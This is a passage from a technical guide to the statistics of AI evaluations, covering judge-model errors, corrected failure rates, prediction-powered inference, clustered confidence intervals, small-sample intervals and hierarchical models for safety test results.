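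With yes-or-no labels, averaging repeated runs of a judge can leave the estimated failure rate shifted even when the judge's errors are random. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of flagging any harmless answer each time it runs. Averaging the labels from 11 runs makes the estimate more precise, but it is still about five points too high. Taking the majority label for each answer removes nearly all of these false alarms. Neither method helps with answers that the judge mislabels more than half the time.

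A judge can also appear more consistent than it is. When Anand (2026) repeated each judge call in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service relaying the calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response 99.8% of the time. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have seemed almost never to change their verdicts.

### Why adding prompts stops helping

Some judges are stricter than others. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, ten times each. The same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10. With $n$ questions, $m$ answers to each and $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, the variance of a model's average score is

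$$\frac{V_{\text{judge}}\,(K_{\text{tot}}-K)}{K\,(K_{\text{tot}}-1)} + \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{nm} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{nmK}$$

Here $V_{\text{judge}}$ is the variance in strictness between judges, $V_{\text{between}}$ and $V_{\text{within}}$ are the between-prompt and within-prompt variances, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. The number of questions does not appear in the judge term, so adding questions can't reduce it.

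For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge variance was 0.95. With 80 questions, one answer per question and one judge, the other three terms add up to only 0.04, so the standard deviation of the score is 0.99 points. Ten times as many questions would reduce it to 0.98.

This calculation treats the judge as a random draw from the panel. An evaluator who always uses the same judge gets almost the same score every time, with the same error. That error differs between models, so it also distorts comparisons between them. Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash tied at 8.02 when Qwen was the judge, but Gemini led by 8.20 to 6.09 when GPT-5.2 was the judge.

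Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers, which takes no more judge calls than using one judge. With five judge calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 20% of simulated evaluations under rotation, compared with 51% under a single judge.

Anand studied how much judges favour particular systems, where a system is a model with a given prompt setup. A judge that favours one model's style does so on every question, so adding questions measures that preference more precisely but doesn't remove it. When two systems are compared, this preference adds $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$ to the variance of each score, where $n_j$ is the number of judges.

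On MT-Bench questions scored from 0 to 5, the smallest difference that a single judge could reliably detect was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 points with 80. These figures imply that adding more questions cannot lower it below about 0.48 points. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were smaller than 0.54 points on this scale.

The limit depends on which judges the evaluator might have used and on their task. In Anand's panel of nine judges, which included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, real differences between systems accounted for 60% of the variance with unlimited questions and one judge, and the judges' preferences accounted for the rest. The share from real differences rose to 80% with only the six current models. It was 99% in a smaller experiment where judges chose between two answers. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points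 more often when its answer came first, so evaluators should run such comparisons in both orders. The same reasoning applies to the many safety tests that use a yes-or-no label for each answer, though the numbers may differ.

Rotation and panels remove only the errors that judges don't share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one judge was confidently wrong. Three language-model judges repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts on them, compared with an expected 121. A majority vote of the three would therefore have been wrong in at least 67 of the 84. The paper suggests that in such cases the written criterion may clearly point to one answer while the reference label gives another. Agreement between judges cannot reveal such errors, so evaluators also need human labels.

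### Correcting a rate for known errors

The *sensitivity* of a judge is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share $p$ of all answers:

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

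Epidemiologists have used this correction for screening tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% flags 3% of answers. The corrected failure rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 1.1%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 11 are harmful, and the judge flags 10 of them. It also flags 20 of the 989 harmless answers, so two thirds of its flags are false alarms. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true failure rate below 16.7% and understates any rate above it.

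The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, and the interval has to reflect that. If $n$ is the number of judged answers, $m_0$ the number of harmless answers that people labelled and $m_1$ the number of harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $q_0$ is the specificity and $q_1$ the sensitivity. The table shows how much each source of uncertainty contributes in the example.

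| Source of uncertainty | 95% margin from this source alone |
|---|---|
| Flagged rate, from 10,000 judged answers | 0.4 points |
| Sensitivity, from 200 harmful answers | 0.05 points |
| Specificity, from 200 harmless answers | 2.2 points |

The specificity estimate of 98% is imprecise because it rests on only four false alarms among 200 harmless answers. The corrected interval runs from 0% to about 3.3%. The uncorrected interval, 2.7% to 3.3%, is much narrower but excludes the best estimate of the true rate. Judging more answers would hardly narrow the corrected interval. People would have to label about 3,800 harmless answers to reduce the margin of error due to specificity to 0.5 percentage points.

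Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

They also worked out when using a judge gives a more precise estimate than having people label a random sample of answers and counting the failures. With the same number of human labels, the corrected estimate from a judge with 94% sensitivity and specificity is more precise only if the true failure rate is between about 8% and 92%. Many safety tests measure rates well below 8%.

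### Human labels on a random subsample

*Prediction-powered inference* can make better use of the same labels. It combines a small sample of human labels with a judge's labels for a much larger set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a version called PPI++ as

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sub}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the failure rate that people found in the subsample, and $\hat p_{\text{sub}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ are the shares of the subsample and the full set that the judge flagged. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the judge influences the result.

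For example, a judge flags 3.0% of 10,000 answers, and people label a random 1,000 of them, finding 13 harmful answers, or 1.3%. The judge flagged 3.4% of this subsample, compared with 3.0% of all the answers, so the subsample probably contains slightly more than its share of harmful answers, and the formula lowers the estimate. With a weight of 0.34, the result is $1.3 - 0.34 \times 0.4$, or about 1.2%.

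The best weight is approximately $\theta(1-\theta)J/[p(1-p)]$, where $J$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the judge in the earlier example, with $J = 0.88$, this gives 0.34. The next table compares the methods for that judge at a true rate of 1.1%, using the same 1,000 human labels for each method.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.66 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 1.0 points |
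| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.87 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 0.34$ | 0.56 points |

Giving the judge full weight makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it, because its false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. With the best weight, the judge improves precision as much as about 370 extra human labels would. If its specificity were 99.9% instead of 98%, the margin would fall to 0.34 points. A judge that raises few false alarms is therefore especially useful when failures are rare.

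Prediction-powered inference gains little from a weak judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If its errors were equally common in both directions and people's votes were evenly split, even unlimited judge labels would reduce the estimate's variance by only 13%.

The subsample also has to be random. If people check only flagged answers, they find the false alarms but none of the failures the judge missed. Most versions of the method require that earlier labels don't influence which cases people label next, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions without this requirement.

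An evaluator who has only an older set of human labels may do better with the sensitivity and specificity correction. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the failure rate differs between the old set and the new one, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so the labellers need to use the same definition of failure as the claim. Young's classifiers rated between 70% and 83% of the same rationales faithful, which shows how much a definition can matter.

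### When error rates differ between models

If a judge has the same error rates for two models, the difference between their flagged rates equals the true difference multiplied by $J$, which understates the gap but preserves its direction. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the flagged rates can show a gap that doesn't exist or reverse a real one.

Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the failures of both. Its specificity is 99% for model A but 97% for model B, perhaps because B's harmless answers contain more technical detail. The judge flags 1.9% of A's answers and 3.9% of B's. Correcting both rates with the average specificity of 98% widens the gap, even though the true rates are equal. A's rate becomes slightly negative, which an evaluator would report as 0%, while B's becomes 2.1%.

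Fiedler found a severe case with real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
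| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction divides by $J$, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates, so it turned a moderate error into a much larger one. Only PPI++ clearly identified the direction of the difference, but its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model with an interval, and making a weaker claim if $J$ is low or differs between the models. Checking this requires human labels for every model, so a shared correction then saves much less labelling.

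Error rates can also depend on the prompt. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and used an automatic scorer to flag unsupported claims. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.92, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% across prompts. These rates came from small samples, so the differences could be due to chance.

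A comparison on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. According to the scorer, a follow-up prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. With a second language model's labels, the difference was 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points larger than the second model's, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Crayton had no human labels, so these figures measure disagreement between two automatic methods.

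One reason for such differences is that a judge may accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. In *Know Thy Judge*, changes such as a different output style also shifted the error rates of safety judges by up to 24 percentage points. A sensitivity measured on one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another model, or for the same model after an update.

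### Reliability scores without human labels

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers have adapted statistics from educational testing that don't require them. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, assume that each answer $j$ has a hidden quality $h_j$. For version $v$ of the judge's instructions, the probability of a score of at least $k$ is

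$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-a_v(h_j-b_{vk})\right)}$$

where $a_v$ measures how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones and $b_{vk}$ is the quality needed for an even chance of scoring at least $k$. They fit this model to scores collected with the original instructions and with versions that contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. A judge passes the first stage if its scores have a similar relationship to quality under every version, and if at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflects differences between answers and not estimation error. Only then do they compare it with human raters.

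The comparison between versions tests whether small changes in wording affect the judge. The 70% threshold is harder to defend, because the result also depends on which answers the judge scores. If the answers are all of similar quality, there is little real variation to detect, and even an excellent judge can fail to meet the threshold.

Zhu (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists, and its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.522. The correct verdicts, which Zhu knew from how the answers were constructed, had a KR-20 of 0.523. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so the 0.522 is not a sign of a poor judge. In simulations with a fixed error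 rate of 4.7%, changing only the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Haiku, the judge, marked 10.4% of missing checklist items as present but only 0.1% of present items as missing, so a pass mark based on its scores would let too many answers through. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an evaluator can see which items to rewrite.

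## Confidence intervals for an average failure rate

A measured failure rate is uncertain even if the judge never makes mistakes, because a test uses a limited number of prompts and answers. Suppose a model answers 200 dangerous requests ten times each and 80 of the 2,000 answers are harmful, a failure rate of 4%. Suppose also that the between-prompt variance is 0.0100 and the average within-prompt variance is 0.0284, which is roughly what we would see if the model failed 29% of the time on 28 of the prompts and never on the rest. The 95% margin of error on the 4% can range from 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on what the evaluator claims and where the prompts came from.

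### Averaging the answers to each prompt

Treating all 2,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96/2000}$, or 0.44 percentage points. That is too small for a claim about new prompts, because the ten answers to each prompt form a cluster.

Current practice largely follows Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. The evaluator averages the answers to each prompt $i$ to get a score $s_i$, and then computes the standard error from the spread of the $n$ scores around their mean $\bar s$:

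$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

In the example, the scores have a variance of $0.0100 + 0.0284/10$, or 0.01284, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.01284/200}$, or 0.80 percentage points. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the two variances separately, because the spread between scores already includes the noise in the answers.

A claim about these 200 prompts alone does require the within-prompt variance. To estimate it, the evaluator averages $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ over the prompts, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of the $K$ answers to prompt $i$ that are failures, and multiplies by $K/(K-1)$. Without the multiplier, the estimate would be too low by a tenth with ten answers per prompt and by half with two. Here the estimate is 0.0284, so with 2000 answers the standard error for the fixed set is $\sqrt{0.0284/2000}$, or 0.38 percentage points.

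Some evaluators instead rerun the whole test a few times and take the standard deviation of the overall scores. This also measures within-prompt noise, but much less precisely. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate.

Pooling all the answers can make the interval much too narrow or much too wide. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the typical model, the pooled interval was half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

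### When prompts come from the same template

Many safety tests expand a small number of original requests into a larger set. Suppose the 200 prompts are really 40 templates with five wordings each, and that the scores of two wordings of the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The prompts are then not independent either. Miller's *clustered standard error* adds a term for each pair of prompts in the same cluster $c$:

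$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

If prompts in a cluster tend to score above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Each template in the example has 20 ordered pairs of different wordings, so there are 800 pairs in total, and the average product is $0.5 \times 0.01284 = 0.00642$. The extra term is $800 \times 0.00642/200^2$, or 0.000128, twice the original squared standard error of 0.000064. Adding the two and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 1.39 points.

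When all clusters have the same size $m$, a shortcut is to multiply the variance by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within clusters. Here the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$. The table shows how the interval depends on the claim for prompts with this structure.

| Claim about | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 prompts | 0.38 points | 3.3% to 4.7% |
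| These 40 templates, in any wording | 0.57 points | 2.9% to 5.1% |
| New templates of the same kind | 1.39 points | 1.3% to 6.7% |

The 0.80-point standard error doesn't appear because it would apply only if the 200 prompts had been unrelated.

In real tests, the correction can be small or can triple the standard error. Miller computed it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, applies the formula to a design much like the example, with 600 requests derived from 60 originals and ten trials of each.

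The evaluator should cluster prompts by whatever a new version of the test would draw afresh, such as templates, rather than by every grouping of similar prompts. Suppose a safety test always includes 20 prompts from each of ten named risk categories. The failure rate may differ greatly between categories, but those differences add no uncertainty to the average because a new version would contain the same ten. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) demonstrated this with MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Groups defined by subject and difficulty appeared strongly clustered, with a correlation of 0.40, but ordinary 95% intervals contained the target 99% of the time when every simulated test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

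### Too few clusters

The clustered formula estimates the differences between clusters from the clusters in the test, and it tends to underestimate them when there are only a few clusters. Qiu measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school maths problems from templates. Every simulated test had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied. Variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74.

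| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, bootstrap of whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, resampling whole templates works far better than ignoring the grouping, but the intervals are still too narrow. With a single cluster, the method fails. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from one software repository, bootstrapping whole repositories gave intervals with zero coverage because every resample contained the same repository.

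Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation $\rho$ from other data, either a pilot with 15 separate maths questions or the public results of ten earlier systems on the programming tasks. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect then brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated designs. This worked for average scores, but not for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell to 76% with ten templates. The same correction may therefore fail for a safety measure such as "at least one harmful answer in 16".

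The example's 40 templates are slightly below the standard minimum of about 50 clusters cited by *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. A common adjustment replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with the value from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus one. For 40 templates, this value is 2.02, which widens the margin only from 2.7 to 2.8 points.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

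Safety teams often want to know whether an update has changed the failure rate. If both versions answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract the scores prompt by prompt and compute the standard error of the differences $d_i$. Miller recommends this *paired* analysis because prompts that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and the subtraction removes the difficulty they share. For prompts in clusters, the formula is

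$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j (d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)}$$

where the sums now include each prompt paired with itself.

Suppose the updated model has the same variances as the original, and the two models' failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. For simplicity, assume again that the 200 prompts are unrelated. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

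| Answers per prompt | One model's failure rate | Difference, separate prompt sets | Difference, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

With one answer per prompt, pairing helps only a little. It reduces the between-prompt variance of the difference from 0.020 to 0.002, but the within-prompt variance stays at 0.0568 because the two models' random draws are independent. More answers per prompt reduce the within-prompt part. Going from 10 to 50 answers per prompt cuts the standard error of the paired difference by about a third, but hardly changes the standard error of a single failure rate.

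Wang's measurements suggest that this pattern is common. In more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models on tests of correctness, such as maths and programming, paired within-prompt noise usually exceeded paired between-prompt noise. On MATH-500, the between-prompt standard error was typically less than half the within-prompt one. It was about a sixth of the within-prompt one for two training runs from the same starting point, tested on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

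HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing the models' results by problem or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging more answers per prompt is therefore worthwhile when the within-prompt variance divided by the number of answers is still large compared with the remaining between-prompt variance. In the example, with ten answers per prompt, within-prompt noise accounts for 22% of the variance of a single failure rate but 74% of the variance of the paired difference. Wang did not study safety tests or correct for clusters, so a safety team should measure both variances on its own prompts. Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired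 standard error with one answer per question is about the same as one model's standard error. In the example, this rule gives 1.39 points, but the actual value is 1.71.

Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for averaging several answers per question. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At the normal temperature, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above one half and always answers wrongly otherwise. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance rises to 1/4, so the total stays the same and extra answers no longer help. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where between-question noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and within-question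 noise at 0.8, while the total barely changed.

With enough answers, even very small differences become statistically significant. Wang gives the example of one model that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. An evaluator should report the size of a difference and say whether it matters.

### More prompts or more answers?

With 200 prompts, the standard error for new, unrelated prompts cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.0100/200}$, or 0.71 points, however many answers are sampled. If new prompts take no effort to obtain, the best use of 2,000 answers is one answer to each of 2,000 prompts, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* derives. The standard error is then 0.44 points.

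New prompts are rarely free, because someone has to write and check them. If a prompt costs $c_p$ and each answer costs $c_g$, including the judge's label, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget uses

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

answers per prompt, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-prompt variance and $\sigma_b^2$ the between-prompt variance. In the example, ten answers are best if a new prompt costs about 35 times as much as an answer. The exact number matters little. In their study, using five answers per problem when the costs called for about 16 made the interval only 1.3% wider than the best design, and using five when about 1.6 was best made it 9% wider.

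How much repetition can narrow the interval depends on the test. For Zhou and colleagues' typical model, unlimited runs would make the interval 14% narrower than a single run would, because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. The study used a low temperature of 0.3, and repetition might have helped more at a higher one. In the safety example, unlimited answers per prompt would narrow the interval by 49%, and ten would achieve most of that reduction. Even when repetition adds little precision, an evaluator needs at least two answers per prompt to estimate the within-prompt variance. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot with two or three runs was enough for planning.

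With 40 templates, unlimited answers would reduce the standard error only from 1.39 to 1.34 points, and unlimited wordings of the same templates would reduce it to 1.27. Doubling the templates to 80 would reduce it to 0.98. An evaluator who wants to make claims about new kinds of request should therefore add new templates rather than reword the old ones.

Messing reached a similar plan for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the plan is to use every available question before adding new wordings of the instructions. Reallocating the budget this way roughly halved the error.

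The same variances determine how large a test has to be to detect a given change. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two models at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula with $K$ answers from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(\omega^2 + 2\sigma_w^2/K\big)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the between-prompt variance of the paired difference, 0.002 in the example. Detecting a change of one point takes about 600 unrelated prompts with ten answers each, or about 250 with 50 answers each. With one answer each, it takes about 4,600 prompts, but that design uses the fewest answers in total.

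### Small test sets

Intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" assume that the estimate is approximately normally distributed and that the standard error is accurate. Both assumptions can fail in small tests, especially when the failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a test happens to contain unusually few failures, the estimated rate is too low, and so is the standard error, which depends on it. The interval is then too low and too narrow, and it has zero width if there are no failures at all.

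Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with between 3 and 100 questions for true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time in tests with 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly.

For independent yes-or-no results, such as one answer to each of 100 unrelated prompts, three alternatives are easy to compute. The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate $\theta$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that $\theta$ implies instead of the one that $\hat p$ implies. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

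$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% *exact binomial interval*, also called Clopper–Pearson, excludes a failure rate only if, at that rate, the chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of one at least as low, is below 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is, and this guarantee often makes the interval wider than necessary.

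The *Beta-Bernoulli interval* is Bayesian, so it starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the analyst assumes about the rate before seeing the data. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely and the test finds $k$ failures in $n$ answers, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\,1+n-k)$. The interval runs from the posterior's 2.5th to 97.5th percentile. Given the prior and the data, the rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval, which is not generally true of an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

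The next table shows each method's interval for a test with four failures in 100 answers. The last column gives the share of 100-answer tests whose interval would contain the true failure rate if that rate were 4%.

| Method | Interval for 4 failures in 100 | Coverage at a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.2% to 7.8% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 1.6% to 9.8% | 93.6% |
| Exact binomial | 1.1% to 9.9% | 96.4% |
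| Beta-Bernoulli | 1.6% to 9.8% | 93.6% |

When the normal interval misses the true failure rate, it usually makes the model look safer than it is. It lies entirely below the true rate in 8.7% of tests and entirely above it in only 0.7%. The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals have slightly less than 95% coverage at this failure rate and more at others, because the number of failures must be a whole number. Bowyer and colleagues found that both intervals had close to 95% coverage on average, even in small tests, and recommend either. For a safety claim that must hold at one particular low failure rate, the exact interval is more cautious.

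These formulas assume independent answers, so they don't apply directly when prompts have several answers or share templates. A simple fix is to replace $n$ with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would give the same standard error. In the example, the effective sample size is $0.0384/0.00802^2$, or about 600, for unrelated prompts, and about 200 for the 40 templates. For unrelated prompts, the Wilson interval is then 2.7% to 5.9%, compared with a normal interval of 2.4% to 5.6%. For the templates, the Wilson interval is 2.0% to 7.7%, compared with a normal interval of 1.3% to 6.7%.

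*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested such adjustments on simulated collections with several texts per person. Normal intervals still had low coverage after the adjustment. With about three texts per person, the Agresti–Coull interval, a close relative of Wilson's, had the best coverage when it was further adjusted for the small number of people. The free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides Wilson and exact intervals, paired tests and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

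### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* describes all the levels of the data together and estimates them in one calculation. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues use for clusters, each prompt has its own failure probability $p_i$ and the $K$ answers to it are independent draws:

$$p_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad \text{failures}_i \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(K, p_i)$$

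Here $\theta$ is the failure rate in the wider population, and $d$ controls how much the failure probability varies between prompts. When $d$ is smaller, these probabilities spread further towards 0 and 1. The correlation between two answers to the same prompt is $1/(d+1)$, so the example's correlation of 0.26 corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.8.

When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, the hierarchical model was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Coverage with Miller's clustered standard error was too low in small tests. The hierarchical model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same model and priors as the analysis. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true rates, its coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal-approximation intervals.

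Real prompts may not follow a beta distribution, but an evaluator can check the fit by comparing the predicted results with the observed ones. In the example, the model predicts that about 165 of the 200 prompts will have no failures in ten answers, 16 will have one, and four will have five or more. The predicted number of prompts that fail all ten times is only 0.06. If two prompts did so, the model would fit badly, and the evaluator might need a separate group for prompts that nearly always fail. For evaluations with few trials, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions, which can represent such groups.

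#### Sharing information between models

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST as AI 800-3, analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with *generalized linear mixed models*. A typical version for model $m$ and question $i$ is

$$\ln\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = a_m + b_i$$

where $a_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. The $b_i$ come from a common distribution, usually a normal one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this approach gave estimates of accuracy on new questions similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals.

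The extra precision requires extra assumptions. In the formula above, a question that is easy for one model is easy for all of them. That may be reasonable for science questions, but two companies may have trained their models to refuse different kinds of request. An evaluator can look for such patterns by fitting the statistical model and comparing predicted and observed failure rates within each category of prompt.

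Estimates for individual questions are useful even if the narrower interval is not. NIST suggests using them to find faulty questions. They also show differences that don't appear in an average. A group of models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their results on any one question were more consistent for the table problems, but those problems differed more from each other.

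#### Priors and overall scores

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework, fits similar statistical models with Bayesian methods. It pulls the estimate for each group of tasks towards the average of the other groups, especially when the group has little data. This *partial pooling* makes estimates for small groups less erratic, but it can also hide a category in which an AI model is unusually dangerous if that category has only a few prompts.

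One of the paper's examples combines Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. For coding, the conventional 95% interval is 44% to 50%, almost the same as the 44% to 49% from the paper's statistical model. Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional standard errors are misleadingly narrow, but they compare a single standard error with the statistical model's 95% interval, which is about four standard errors wide.

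Their overall score also differs from the simple average because the two weight coding and reasoning differently. The simple average is about 78% because most of the questions test reasoning, while the model's estimate lies midway between the scores of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Both are valid, but they estimate different quantities. An evaluator who wants both areas to count equally can average the two scores directly.

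The example also shows why priors need checking. Its prior for the spread between areas, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$), puts 95% of the probability below 0.2, yet the two scores differ by about 1.8 in log-odds. The prior hardly affects the separate scores, because each area has thousands of answers. But two areas provide very little information about the spread between areas, so the interval for the overall score depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting the model, which would expose this kind of mismatch. They also list checks that the sampling algorithm has converged, but a model can pass all of them and still fit the data badly.

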